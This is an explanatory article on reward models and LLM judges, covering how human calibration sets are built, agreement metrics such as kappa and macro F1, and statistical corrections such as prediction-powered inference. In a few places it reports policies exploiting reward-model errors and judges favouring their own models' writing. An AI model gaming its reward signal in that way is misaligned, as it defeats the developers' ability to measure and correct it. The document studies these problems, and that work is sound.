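# Human calibration sets for reward models, and the limits of human labelling for unverifiable tasks

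## What reward models are and why they are checked against human labels

A reward model gives a language model's output a numerical score that predicts how good a person would find it. Developers use it in the later stages of training, when the language model has already learned to continue text and the aim is to make its answers useful. The language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy. Reward models make mistakes, so developers compare their scores with people's verdicts on a small sample of outputs, called the calibration set.

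People could in principle score every output, but there are far too many. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million answers, each allowed to run to tens of thousands of words. Even at five minutes per answer, reading them would take about 440,000 hours, or 220 years of full-time work. Smaller research runs also produce too many outputs for people to score. The run in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) produced 1,280 attempts per step over 500 steps, or 640,000 in all. People would also score too slowly, because the algorithm needs the scores from one step before it can take the next.

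DeepSeek needed no readers for that run because a program could check the answers to its questions. Programs can't check most writing, advice or research this way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways around this problem. The oldest of these is to collect human judgements once and build an evaluator from them that can score any number of later outputs.

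### From human comparisons to a score

The standard pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early and clear example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors, who read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward model to predict those choices and trained the policy against it for a million episodes. In each episode the policy wrote one summary and received one score.

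The contractors compared summaries instead of marking them out of ten because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, people often find comparisons easier and make them more reliably. But a training algorithm needs a number for each output. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assumes every output has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one to the other:

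$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *A* and *B* are two answers to it, and *r* is the reward model's score. If *A* scores 2.0 and *B* scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person will prefer *A*. If the scores were equal, the probability would be one half.

The reward model is fitted by reducing a penalty on each labelled pair, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person preferred *A*, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, and the algorithm slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the person preferred *B*, the penalty is about 1.70, and the algorithm narrows the gap with a push more than four times as strong. Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict people's choices. This method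 is logistic regression on score differences.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the researchers added a layer that outputs one number to a model with 72 billion parameters, then trained it for one pass over a set of human preference pairs, having found that longer training did not help. The label sets are large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which is openly licensed, has over 40,000 human-annotated samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that in the best-known early recipe, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts and the policy then trained on 31,000.

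The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. This does little harm in training. DeepSeek's algorithm, for example, subtracts from each score the average over all answers to the same question, so any constant added to all the scores cancels out. But it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what share of a model's answers is acceptable, or which answers are safe to send to a customer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that a score of 2.0 is not a probability that the answer is correct. Converting it into one takes an extra step and more data.

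Preference labels record judgements that people made under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels learns to reward it too. OpenAI called its own reward model "only a proxy for human preferences", fitted to a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, and found that optimising the policy too hard against it eventually made the summaries worse.

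### Judges

A newer kind of scorer is the judge, a general language model that a developer prompts or fine-tunes to grade outputs. When a policy trains on its grades, the judge serves as a reward model. Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) outlines a method in which the judge assesses each criterion separately and the training code combines the results into one number. A rubric for summaries of medical trials might give two points for the correct main finding, one for the number of patients and one for plain language. A summary that omits only the number of patients would earn three points out of four, or a reward of 0.75.

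*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes two other arrangements. For tasks that no program can check, a judge compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer, and the policy earns a reward when its answer wins. For long research reports, a second judge marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

DeepSeek's models show how quickly language models have replaced human labellers as judges. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company still trained a conventional reward model for helpfulness, but an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the 66,000 pairs used to train it. The researchers queried DeepSeek-V3 four times per pair, shuffling the order of the two answers, and kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they dropped conventional reward models. The policy itself grades outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning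 improves both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this works better with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". With fewer human labels, the grading depends more on each one.

### The calibration set

*TAG* (2026), which describes a system for generating and testing documents and code, explains the risk of replacing slow expert review with a judge. If the judge accepts work that the expert would have rejected, the developer has removed the quality control along with the delay. The judge's own scores won't show this, so someone has to check a sample of the work.

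*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a calibration set as the outputs that both people and the LLM judge have labelled, a definition that fits most uses. Researchers can use these outputs to estimate how often the judge passes good work and how often it fails bad work, then correct its scores on the outputs that only the judge has labelled.

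Developers use training labels to fit a reward model and calibration labels to test it. A reward model may reproduce the choices it was trained on and still misjudge new outputs, so its agreement with the training labels is poor evidence of how well it works. Training uses tens of thousands of comparisons, while calibration sometimes uses only a few dozen outputs or fewer.

People do not always separate the labels used to tune a judge from the labels used to test it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark of 54 directories of software agents' skills. Senior engineers scored 15 of them on four aspects of quality and overall, and settled their disagreements by consensus. The researchers then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Because the same 15 directories were used for both tuning and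 testing, I expect the error on the other 39 to be larger than 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that most of their "ground truth" comes from a model, and say the alternative was to have no benchmark. *Dr-CiK* (2026) separates the two more carefully. To build a forecasting benchmark, the researchers had people label a preliminary batch of tasks, revised the judges' prompts until the judges were at least as strict as the human majority, and then left those tasks out of the final benchmark.

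The word "calibration" causes some confusion, because it has two other meanings in the same literature. In statistics, a forecaster is calibrated if events to which the forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to judges through the expected calibration error. One sorts the judge's grades into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of grades on which people agree, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

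$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{agreement}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If a judge gives 90% confidence on 100 grades and people agree with 75 of them, the calibration gap at that confidence level is 0.15. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to Bradley–Terry reward models, using prompts with four candidate answers, one of which is right. A perfectly calibrated scorer can still be useless. If 70% of the outputs in a batch are good, a judge that gives every output a 70% chance of being good is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

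The other meaning of calibration is bringing raters' standards into line, before or during a labelling project, by having them score the same items and discuss their differences. OpenAI monitored how often its contractors agreed with its researchers and gave the contractors frequent feedback. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) had four to six people independently rate each of roughly 50 philosophical and similar arguments, then discuss them for seven to eight hours in total. Sessions like these make labels more consistent, but they cannot show that the shared standard is right.

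### Tasks that no machine can check

Lee and colleagues state an assumption that most work on calibration sets shares: people can tell whether an output is correct, any disagreement has been resolved, and the human verdict counts as the ground truth. Strictly, a label is somebody's opinion of the ground truth, and how far it can differ from the truth depends on the task.

A reward differs little from the quality it is meant to measure when a machine can check the answer. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) counts a task as verifiable only if a program is almost certain to reject wrong solutions and accept right ones, which rules out requests like "make this game more fun". DeepSeek's mathematics questions came close to this standard. The policy wrote its final answer in a box, and a rule compared it with the known result. For programming problems, the code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek did not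 use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit the models' errors in long training runs.

A task is unverifiable, or "fuzzy", if no available procedure can determine in time whether an output is right. Yang and colleagues point out that this depends on the checking procedure, not the subject. Many tasks are partly verifiable. For example, a program can confirm that an essay is under 500 words but not that it is good. The value of human labels varies a lot among unverifiable tasks, and it helps to distinguish three situations.

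In the most favourable case, experts can judge an output well but have time for only a few. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study this case with short stories and with plans for AI safety experiments, each about a thousand words long. An experienced researcher can read such a plan and say whether the experiment is worth running. But training a policy directly on expert grades took on the order of 100,000 graded samples, which was feasible only because a stronger language model did the grading in place of human experts. At half an hour per plan, human experts would need 50,000 hours, or around 25 working years. Since the labels are good but expert time is scarce, statistical methods that get more information from a small sample are most useful here.

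Experts have no method for settling some contested questions, however much time they spend. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version of the set of arguments that Cooper and colleagues rated, gives philosophy as the prototype and forecasts of the far future as another example. Newcomb's problem in decision theory is a standard case. You may take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Philosophers have argued for over half a century about whether to take one box or both, so a label of "correct" on either answer mostly records which side the labeller is on. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask people to rate individual arguments. The research group Epoch AI notes in its description of the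 dataset that experts can often judge the quality of an argument even when they disagree about the conclusion.

The hardest case is when human judgement errs in a consistent direction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) reserves the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for this. It contrasts them with spotting a bus in a photograph, which is fuzzy because nobody can write down the exact rule, yet people do it reliably. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed light must travel. It took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to end that belief. If leading physicists had marked explanations of light as right or wrong for a calibration set in 1880, they would have agreed closely, and so would a larger panel. A judge that matched their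 labels would have made the same mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a present-day task, deciding whether a body of test results shows that a new AI system is safe. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system to find out, so they must reason from indirect evidence. The task can combine all of these difficulties: few people are qualified to do it, they disagree about what the evidence means, and they may share a false assumption.

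## How a calibration set is built and what agreement measures

A developer builds a calibration set by choosing outputs, writing instructions for the raters, hiding anything that might sway them, collecting a second rating on at least some items and settling disagreements. A mistake at any of these steps can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

### Choosing the outputs

The simplest method is to draw outputs at random from those the judge will grade. The judge's error rate on the sample then estimates its error rate on the whole batch. But if only 5% of the outputs are bad, a sample of 100 will contain about five bad ones, too few to tell how often the judge catches bad work.

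A stratified sample avoids this problem by taking a set number of outputs from each of several groups. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which two language models had to solve a puzzle together, each seeing only part of it. To test a judge that labelled four aspects of these conversations, they chose 50 failures and 50 successes, spread about evenly over three kinds of puzzle and covering all 11 models. They also made sure both possible labels occurred for every aspect.

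The drawback of stratifying is that agreement in the sample differs from agreement in the batch. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs and fails 60% of bad ones. It is right 91.5% of the time in a batch that is 90% good, but 77.5% of the time in a sample that is half good and half bad. To get the batch figure from the sample, the developer has to weight the judge's accuracy on each group by that group's share of the batch.

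The same caution applies to samples weighted towards hard cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed physicians' labels from OpenAI's medical benchmark and found that physicians mostly agree about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. A set full of borderline answers is useful for finding a judge's weaknesses, but people will agree less on it, so its agreement figure can't be compared with one from a random sample.

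A sample can cover a subject well but include answers from too few models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) drew three items at random from each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all, but every answer came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The check therefore provides no direct evidence about how the grader scores other models' answers.

### Writing the instructions

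Raters need to know what each label means, especially near the boundaries. Sun and colleagues gave their raters definitions, worked examples from real conversations and a list of common boundary cases. One of the four labels recorded whether every claim in the conversation could be traced to information that one of the models had. Under the guideline, a wrong final answer was not in itself a violation. Without that rule, a rater who saw that the models got the puzzle wrong might have marked the conversation down on every label.

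Fine distinctions make labels less reliable. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond when a user disputes their answer. Raters recorded whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim, and two experts chose the same category for 69% of replies. Much of their disagreement was over how far the model had revised its claim. Merging the four categories into two, for claims kept and claims dropped, increased agreement between the experts, but the merged labels no longer distinguished a softened claim from a repeated one.

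Raters can agree almost unanimously when a rubric contains only criteria that are easy to check. This happened in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks whose criteria specify computed values, tolerances, required fields and formatting. Such agreement shows that people can apply the criteria, but not that the criteria capture good work, and there are signs that they sometimes don't. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that HealthBench and other medical datasets were less able to distinguish certain types of error, and examined the rubrics to find out why.

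Criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compares the 1,135 criteria in a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. A language model did most of the comparison, with manual checks. In this comparison, the guidelines supported 881 criteria, contradicted 28, and had no relevant information on another 67. If a physician and a judge both apply a mistaken criterion faithfully, their agreement will count as a success for the judge in the calibration set.

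### Hiding the judge's verdict

Sun and colleagues' raters did not know which model had produced a conversation, how it had scored or what label the judge had given it. The three physicians in the clinical reasoning benchmark could not see each other's verdicts or the grader's. This blinding guards against anchoring, where people's estimates drift towards a number they have already seen.

*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade small models' answers to questions about photographs of industrial products, such as whether a bottle was damaged and where. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities and overall. To check the grading, five people reviewed a random 5% of the questions, or 370. Each reviewer saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's score and explanation, then entered "y" to agree with the score or "n" to disagree. Reviewers entered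 "y" 93.8% of the time, or for about 347 of the 370.

This figure measures how often people found a score acceptable after reading an argument for it. In one published example, a small model correctly described a chip in the rim of a bottle, and GPT-5 gave the answer 4 overall because it left out the location. A reviewer who would have given it 3 or 5 could easily read that explanation and enter "y". Arunan and colleagues considered blind scoring, but judged that assigning five related scores to hundreds of answers would tire the reviewers, and that a smaller sample would be too small to be useful. To reduce anchoring, they chose reviewers who had not helped to write or check the correct answers. That prevents anchoring on earlier work, but the reviewers still saw GPT-5's score. Asking for only an overall score would have made blind scoring less work.

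Human graders can approve nearly all of an automated judge's grades even when their own independent scores agree with it only weakly. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports both measures for the same judge. The graders first wrote their own rubrics and scored the answers independently, then reviewed the judge's grades. They rated 96% of those grades acceptable or mainly acceptable, but their own scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the judge's, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation. The graders agreed with one another about as weakly, so the judge may have been no worse than a person.

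### Second ratings and disputes

With one label per item, a developer cannot tell how much the labels depend on who gave them. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts compared work by GPT-5 with work by a human professional. OpenAI then asked other experts in the same occupation to rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of the new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work.

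Labelling every item twice doubles the work, so many researchers label only part of the set twice. Alnasser and colleagues had one expert label 320 replies and a second expert label 100 of those, without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

When raters disagree, the developer can take a majority vote, ask the raters to discuss the item, or have another person decide. Each method produces a single label that doesn't show the disagreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, and adjudication settled the rest. At least one physician had therefore initially disagreed with about a quarter of the final "gold" labels. Dropping the disputed items instead would leave an easier set and make the judge look better than it is.

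Final labels also complicate the comparison between judges and people, because a physician whose vote helped decide a label is more likely to match it. The clinical reasoning benchmark avoids this by scoring each of its three physicians against the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides.

### Agreement rate, kappa and rank correlation

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two sources give the same label. For a reward model that scores pairs of answers, it is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Choosing at random would give a rate of about 50%. Frick, Li and colleagues provide 16,038 human-labelled pairs for measuring agreement in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

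With pass-or-fail labels, chance agreement can be much higher than half. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 outputs and a judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, although it has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To find *pₑ*, one imagines that both sources hand out labels at random while keeping their overall pass rates. Here people pass 90% and the judge passes 100%, so both would pass an item 90% of the time and both would fail it 0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90, and

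$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0$$

Suppose a second judge passes 85 of the 90 good outputs and fails 5 of the 10 bad ones. It also agrees with people 90% of the time. But it passes 90 outputs in all, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, such as a 4 where the other rater gave a 5.

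Kappa can understate agreement when almost all the labels are the same. Arunan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, grade one small model's answers, and compared its scores with GPT-5's. The weighted kappa was 0.88 for the overall score but only 0.17 for style and clarity, even though both judges' average style scores were between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5. Gemini gave almost everything a 5 and GPT-5 occasionally gave a 4. Because the scores varied so little, those few differences pulled kappa down. Kappa is best reported with the agreement rate and the number of items under each label.

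Medical benchmarks often use a third measure, macro F1. For the label "pass", F1 is twice the number of correct passes, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false passes and the false fails. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "pass" and the F1 for "fail", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. *ClinConsensus* (2026) recommends it for this reason. The judge that passes everything scores 0.95 on passes and 0 on fails, for a macro F1 of 0.47.

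Rank correlation serves a different purpose. A developer who wants to know which of several models is best may not care whether the judge is strict, as long as it puts them in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of *n* items using *d*, the difference between an item's two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If people rank four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, then B and C are each one place out and the correlation is 0.8. A judge that scores every model ten points higher than people do still has a correlation of 1.

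*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by how often they encouraged unhealthy attachment and similar behaviour. Replacing the judge with either of two others barely changed the ranking, with correlations of at least 0.96, but a bias shared by all three judges would not lower the correlation. The models' violation rates also ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%, and a high correlation over such a wide range is little evidence that a judge can separate two models that differ by a percentage point or two.

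### Comparing the judge with a second person

Alnasser and colleagues compared a judge's labels with those of two experts. On whether a model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim, the judge's agreement with the first expert was low, with a kappa of 0.52, but the two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. The judge's low score therefore reflects a difficulty that people share. Across all four of the study's labels, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.67 and the second expert's was 0.58.

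Similar figures don't prove that the judge is as good as a person. With only 100 doubly rated replies, the human kappa of 0.54 has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. The judge and the second expert may also disagree with the first expert about different replies. If the judge made mistakes only on replies that people find hard, it should do well on the replies that both experts labelled the same way. It did for three of the four labels, matching the experts on 84% to 96% of such replies, but for the four-way label it matched them on only 44.9%. That figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the categories into kept and dropped, so most of the judge's mistakes on these replies were about the degree of revision.

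The comparison also depends on what the judge is scored against. In Sun and colleagues' study, the four experts' Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 on whether the claims were traceable, while the judge reached 0.71 against the experts' majority vote. On the other three labels, the experts scored between 0.57 and 0.69 with one another, and the judge scored between 0.51 and 0.73 against the majority. A majority vote cancels some of each person's quirks, so it is easier to match than another individual, and the judge's higher score on traceability doesn't show that it is better than the experts. A fair test would score each expert against the majority of the others.

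The human graders' expertise also matters. RAND, a research organisation, found that its best automated grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert human graders, or in some cases better. This is a lower standard than matching specialists.

### The checks on HealthBench and GDPval

HealthBench provides one of the largest checks of this kind. A language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer in a conversation about health meets each criterion in a rubric. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the data for checking this grader contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and some by as many as five.

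The physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against their labels, and OpenAI concluded that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. Macro F1 was a sensible choice because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would have agreed with 77% of their labels but scored a macro F1 of about 0.44.

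Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would have done little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and that removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Nearly all the disagreement was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that giving raters fuller information could help, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

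Later studies have repeated the check with other graders, with mixed results. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, tested Gemma-4-31B on the same 29,511 cases. The model scored 0.698, while physicians compared with their colleagues scored 0.672. The graders in *JHealthBench-L* scored lower than physicians on an overlapping sample of 52 English conversations, at 0.667 to 0.674 against 0.728. OpenAI strengthened the physician review for HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three phases.

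GDPval covers jobs from nursing to commercial property, and its outputs are much longer. An expert sees a model's work and a professional's work on the same task, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A first grading took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 of the expert's time, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. A preference for the model's work scores 1, a preference for the professional's scores 0, and a tie scores 0.5. Agreement on a task is 1 minus the difference between the two verdicts' scores, so a tie counts as half agreement with either preference.

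The automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time on this measure, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader often could not handle, for example because they needed internet access. Agreement would probably be lower on tasks of that kind.

Agreement was highest on work by the weakest models. OpenAI suggests this is because such work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, but part of the effect may be the base-rate problem that kappa corrects. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional would agree with the experts on up to 87.5% of GPT-4o's tasks, depending on the number of ties. OpenAI decided against kappa because the verdicts have an order, with a tie in the middle, but weighted kappa can handle ordered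 verdicts.

### Why high agreement can still produce the wrong ranking

GDPval's grader agreed less with experts when grading work by strong OpenAI models, and OpenAI linked this to evidence that models favour their own writing. An average agreement rate hides such differences. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much they can distort an evaluation in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

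Let *b* be the share of a model's outputs that are truly good, *p* the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) and *q* its specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails). The judge can make two kinds of error. False passes make up (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) of all outputs, and false fails make up (1 − *p*)*b*. The agreement rate and the judge bias, which is the judge's average score minus the true average, are then

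$$\text{agreement} = 1 - (\text{false passes} + \text{false fails})$$

$$\text{bias} = \text{false passes} - \text{false fails}$$

If the agreement rate is *r*, the judge's false passes and false fails together make up 1 − *r* of the outputs. The bias in the model's score is the share of false passes minus the share of false fails. If the errors are evenly split, the bias is zero. If they are all false passes, the judge overstates the score by 1 − *r*, and if they are all false fails, it understates the score by the same amount. These extremes are possible only if there are enough bad outputs to pass wrongly or enough good ones to fail wrongly.

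A judge with 90% agreement can overestimate one model's score by up to 10 points and underestimate another's by up to 10. Suppose model A's true score is 70% and model B's is 85%. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of A's outputs and wrongly fails 10% of B's, it reports 80% for A and 75% for B, so the worse model ranks higher even though the judge is right about 90% of each model's outputs. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the agreement rate. That is 20 points here, but the best models often differ by a few points or less. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart from agreement alone, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

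This is a worst case, and it requires the bias to differ between models. If the judge scored every model 10 points too high, the ranking would not change. Dorner and colleagues therefore give the example of a judge grading models that are better than it is, where the bias varies in a way that distorts the ranking.

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a judge answers 80 correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so its true score is 85. Model B gets those 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 questions both got right and the 15 both got wrong (a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer). B scores 85, because it shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes. Each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong lowers the model's score, so among models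 that are right wherever the judge is right, agreement with the judge reverses the true ranking.

Real models don't improve so neatly, and when a question has more than two options, they can choose different wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues tested the idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. They also used Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade the top ten real models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking of the real models was badly scrambled, but not fully reversed. The argument is weaker where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where the judge has a reliable reference answer.

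Two graders can agree with physicians almost equally well and still have different biases. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B had macro F1 scores of 0.709 and 0.698. Yet when *MeditronFO* regraded gpt-oss-120b with Gemma-4-31B, the model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of the benchmark than OpenAI had reported, and higher on two other parts. No single adjustment could convert one grader's scores into the other's, so *MeditronFO* compared models only under the same grader. This removes the effect of any leniency the grader shows equally to all models. To detect leniency towards a particular model, a developer needs human labels on that model's outputs, and can also use those labels to correct its score.

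## Correcting a judge's scores with a small labelled sample

Suppose a judge has graded a very large number of a model's outputs and passed 70% of them. A developer wants to know what share people would pass, and can afford human labels for 200 randomly chosen outputs. The developer can combine these labels with the judge's grades in two main ways. One is to estimate the judge's error rates from the labels and work backwards from the 70%. The other is to measure the judge's average error on the labelled outputs and subtract it from the 70%.

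### Dividing out the judge's error rates

As before, let *b* be the share of outputs that are truly good, *p* the judge's sensitivity and *q* its specificity. The judge passes a share *p* of the good outputs and a share 1 − *q* of the bad ones, so its overall pass rate *a* is

$$a = p\,b + (1-q)(1-b)$$

Solving for *b* gives the correction:

$$b = \frac{a + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

If the labelled outputs show that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60, or 66.7%. The judge's raw score of 70% was therefore 3.3 points too high. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges.

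The denominator is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. The first equation shows that when the true rate rises by one point, the judge's pass rate rises by only *J* points, so raw scores understate the differences between models. With *J* at 0.6, this judge would pass 60% of outputs from a model whose true rate is 50%, and 84% from a model whose true rate is 90%. Its pass rate is correct on average only for a model whose true rate is 75%.

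Dividing by *J* reverses the compression of the scores, but it also magnifies errors. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected score when *J* is 0.6, and 10 points when *J* is 0.1. The formula can also give a score below 0% or above 100%. If the judge had passed 25% of the outputs, the corrected score would be −8%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero.

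### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a correction that does not require the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's mean score on the large sample and adds the mean human-minus-judge difference on the labelled outputs:

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (h_k - j_k)$$

Here *j* is 1 if the judge passes an output and 0 if not, *h* is the same for the human label, *N* is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and *n* is the number that both the judge and a human have graded. In the example, a third of the outputs are bad and the judge passes 30% of those, so false passes make up 10% of all outputs. False fails make up 6.7%. The mean difference is therefore −3.3 points, and the estimate is again 66.7%.

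This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the judge's mean appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A bad judge makes it less precise. Dorner and colleagues give the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-j)}{n}$$

When *N* is very large, the first term is close to zero. The variance from human labels alone is Var(*h*)/*n*, so the judge helps only if the human-minus-judge difference varies less than the human labels do. In the example, Var(*h*) is 0.667 × 0.333, or 0.222. The difference is nonzero for 16.7% of outputs, so its variance is 0.167 − 0.033², or 0.166. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance divided by *n*, so adding the judge reduces it from 6.5 points to 5.6 points.

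The number of labels needed can also rise. In a deforestation study in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the researchers swapped their predictor for a cruder one and then needed 40 labels to reach a conclusion that took 35 without any predictor. In a protein study, they kept only 1,000 unlabelled items, which made the first term of the variance matter, and needed 869 labels instead of 652.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

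$$\hat b_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar j_N - \bar j_n)$$

The estimate starts from the share of labelled outputs that people passed. The bracketed term is the difference between the judge's pass rate on the large sample and its pass rate on the labelled outputs, which shows whether the labelled outputs were unusually easy or hard. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores.

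Suppose people pass 69% of the labelled outputs, while the judge passes 74% of them and 70% of the large sample. The labelled outputs seem to be better than average, so the estimate for the large sample should be lower than 69%. The plain correction subtracts the full 4 points and gives 65%, which is too low because an output the judge passes is not always good. In the example, 85.7% of the outputs the judge passes are good, as are 22.2% of those it fails. Each extra point of judge passes therefore adds only 0.635 points of good outputs. Subtracting 0.635 × 4, or about 2.5 points, gives 66.5%.

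The weight that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,j)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(j)}$$

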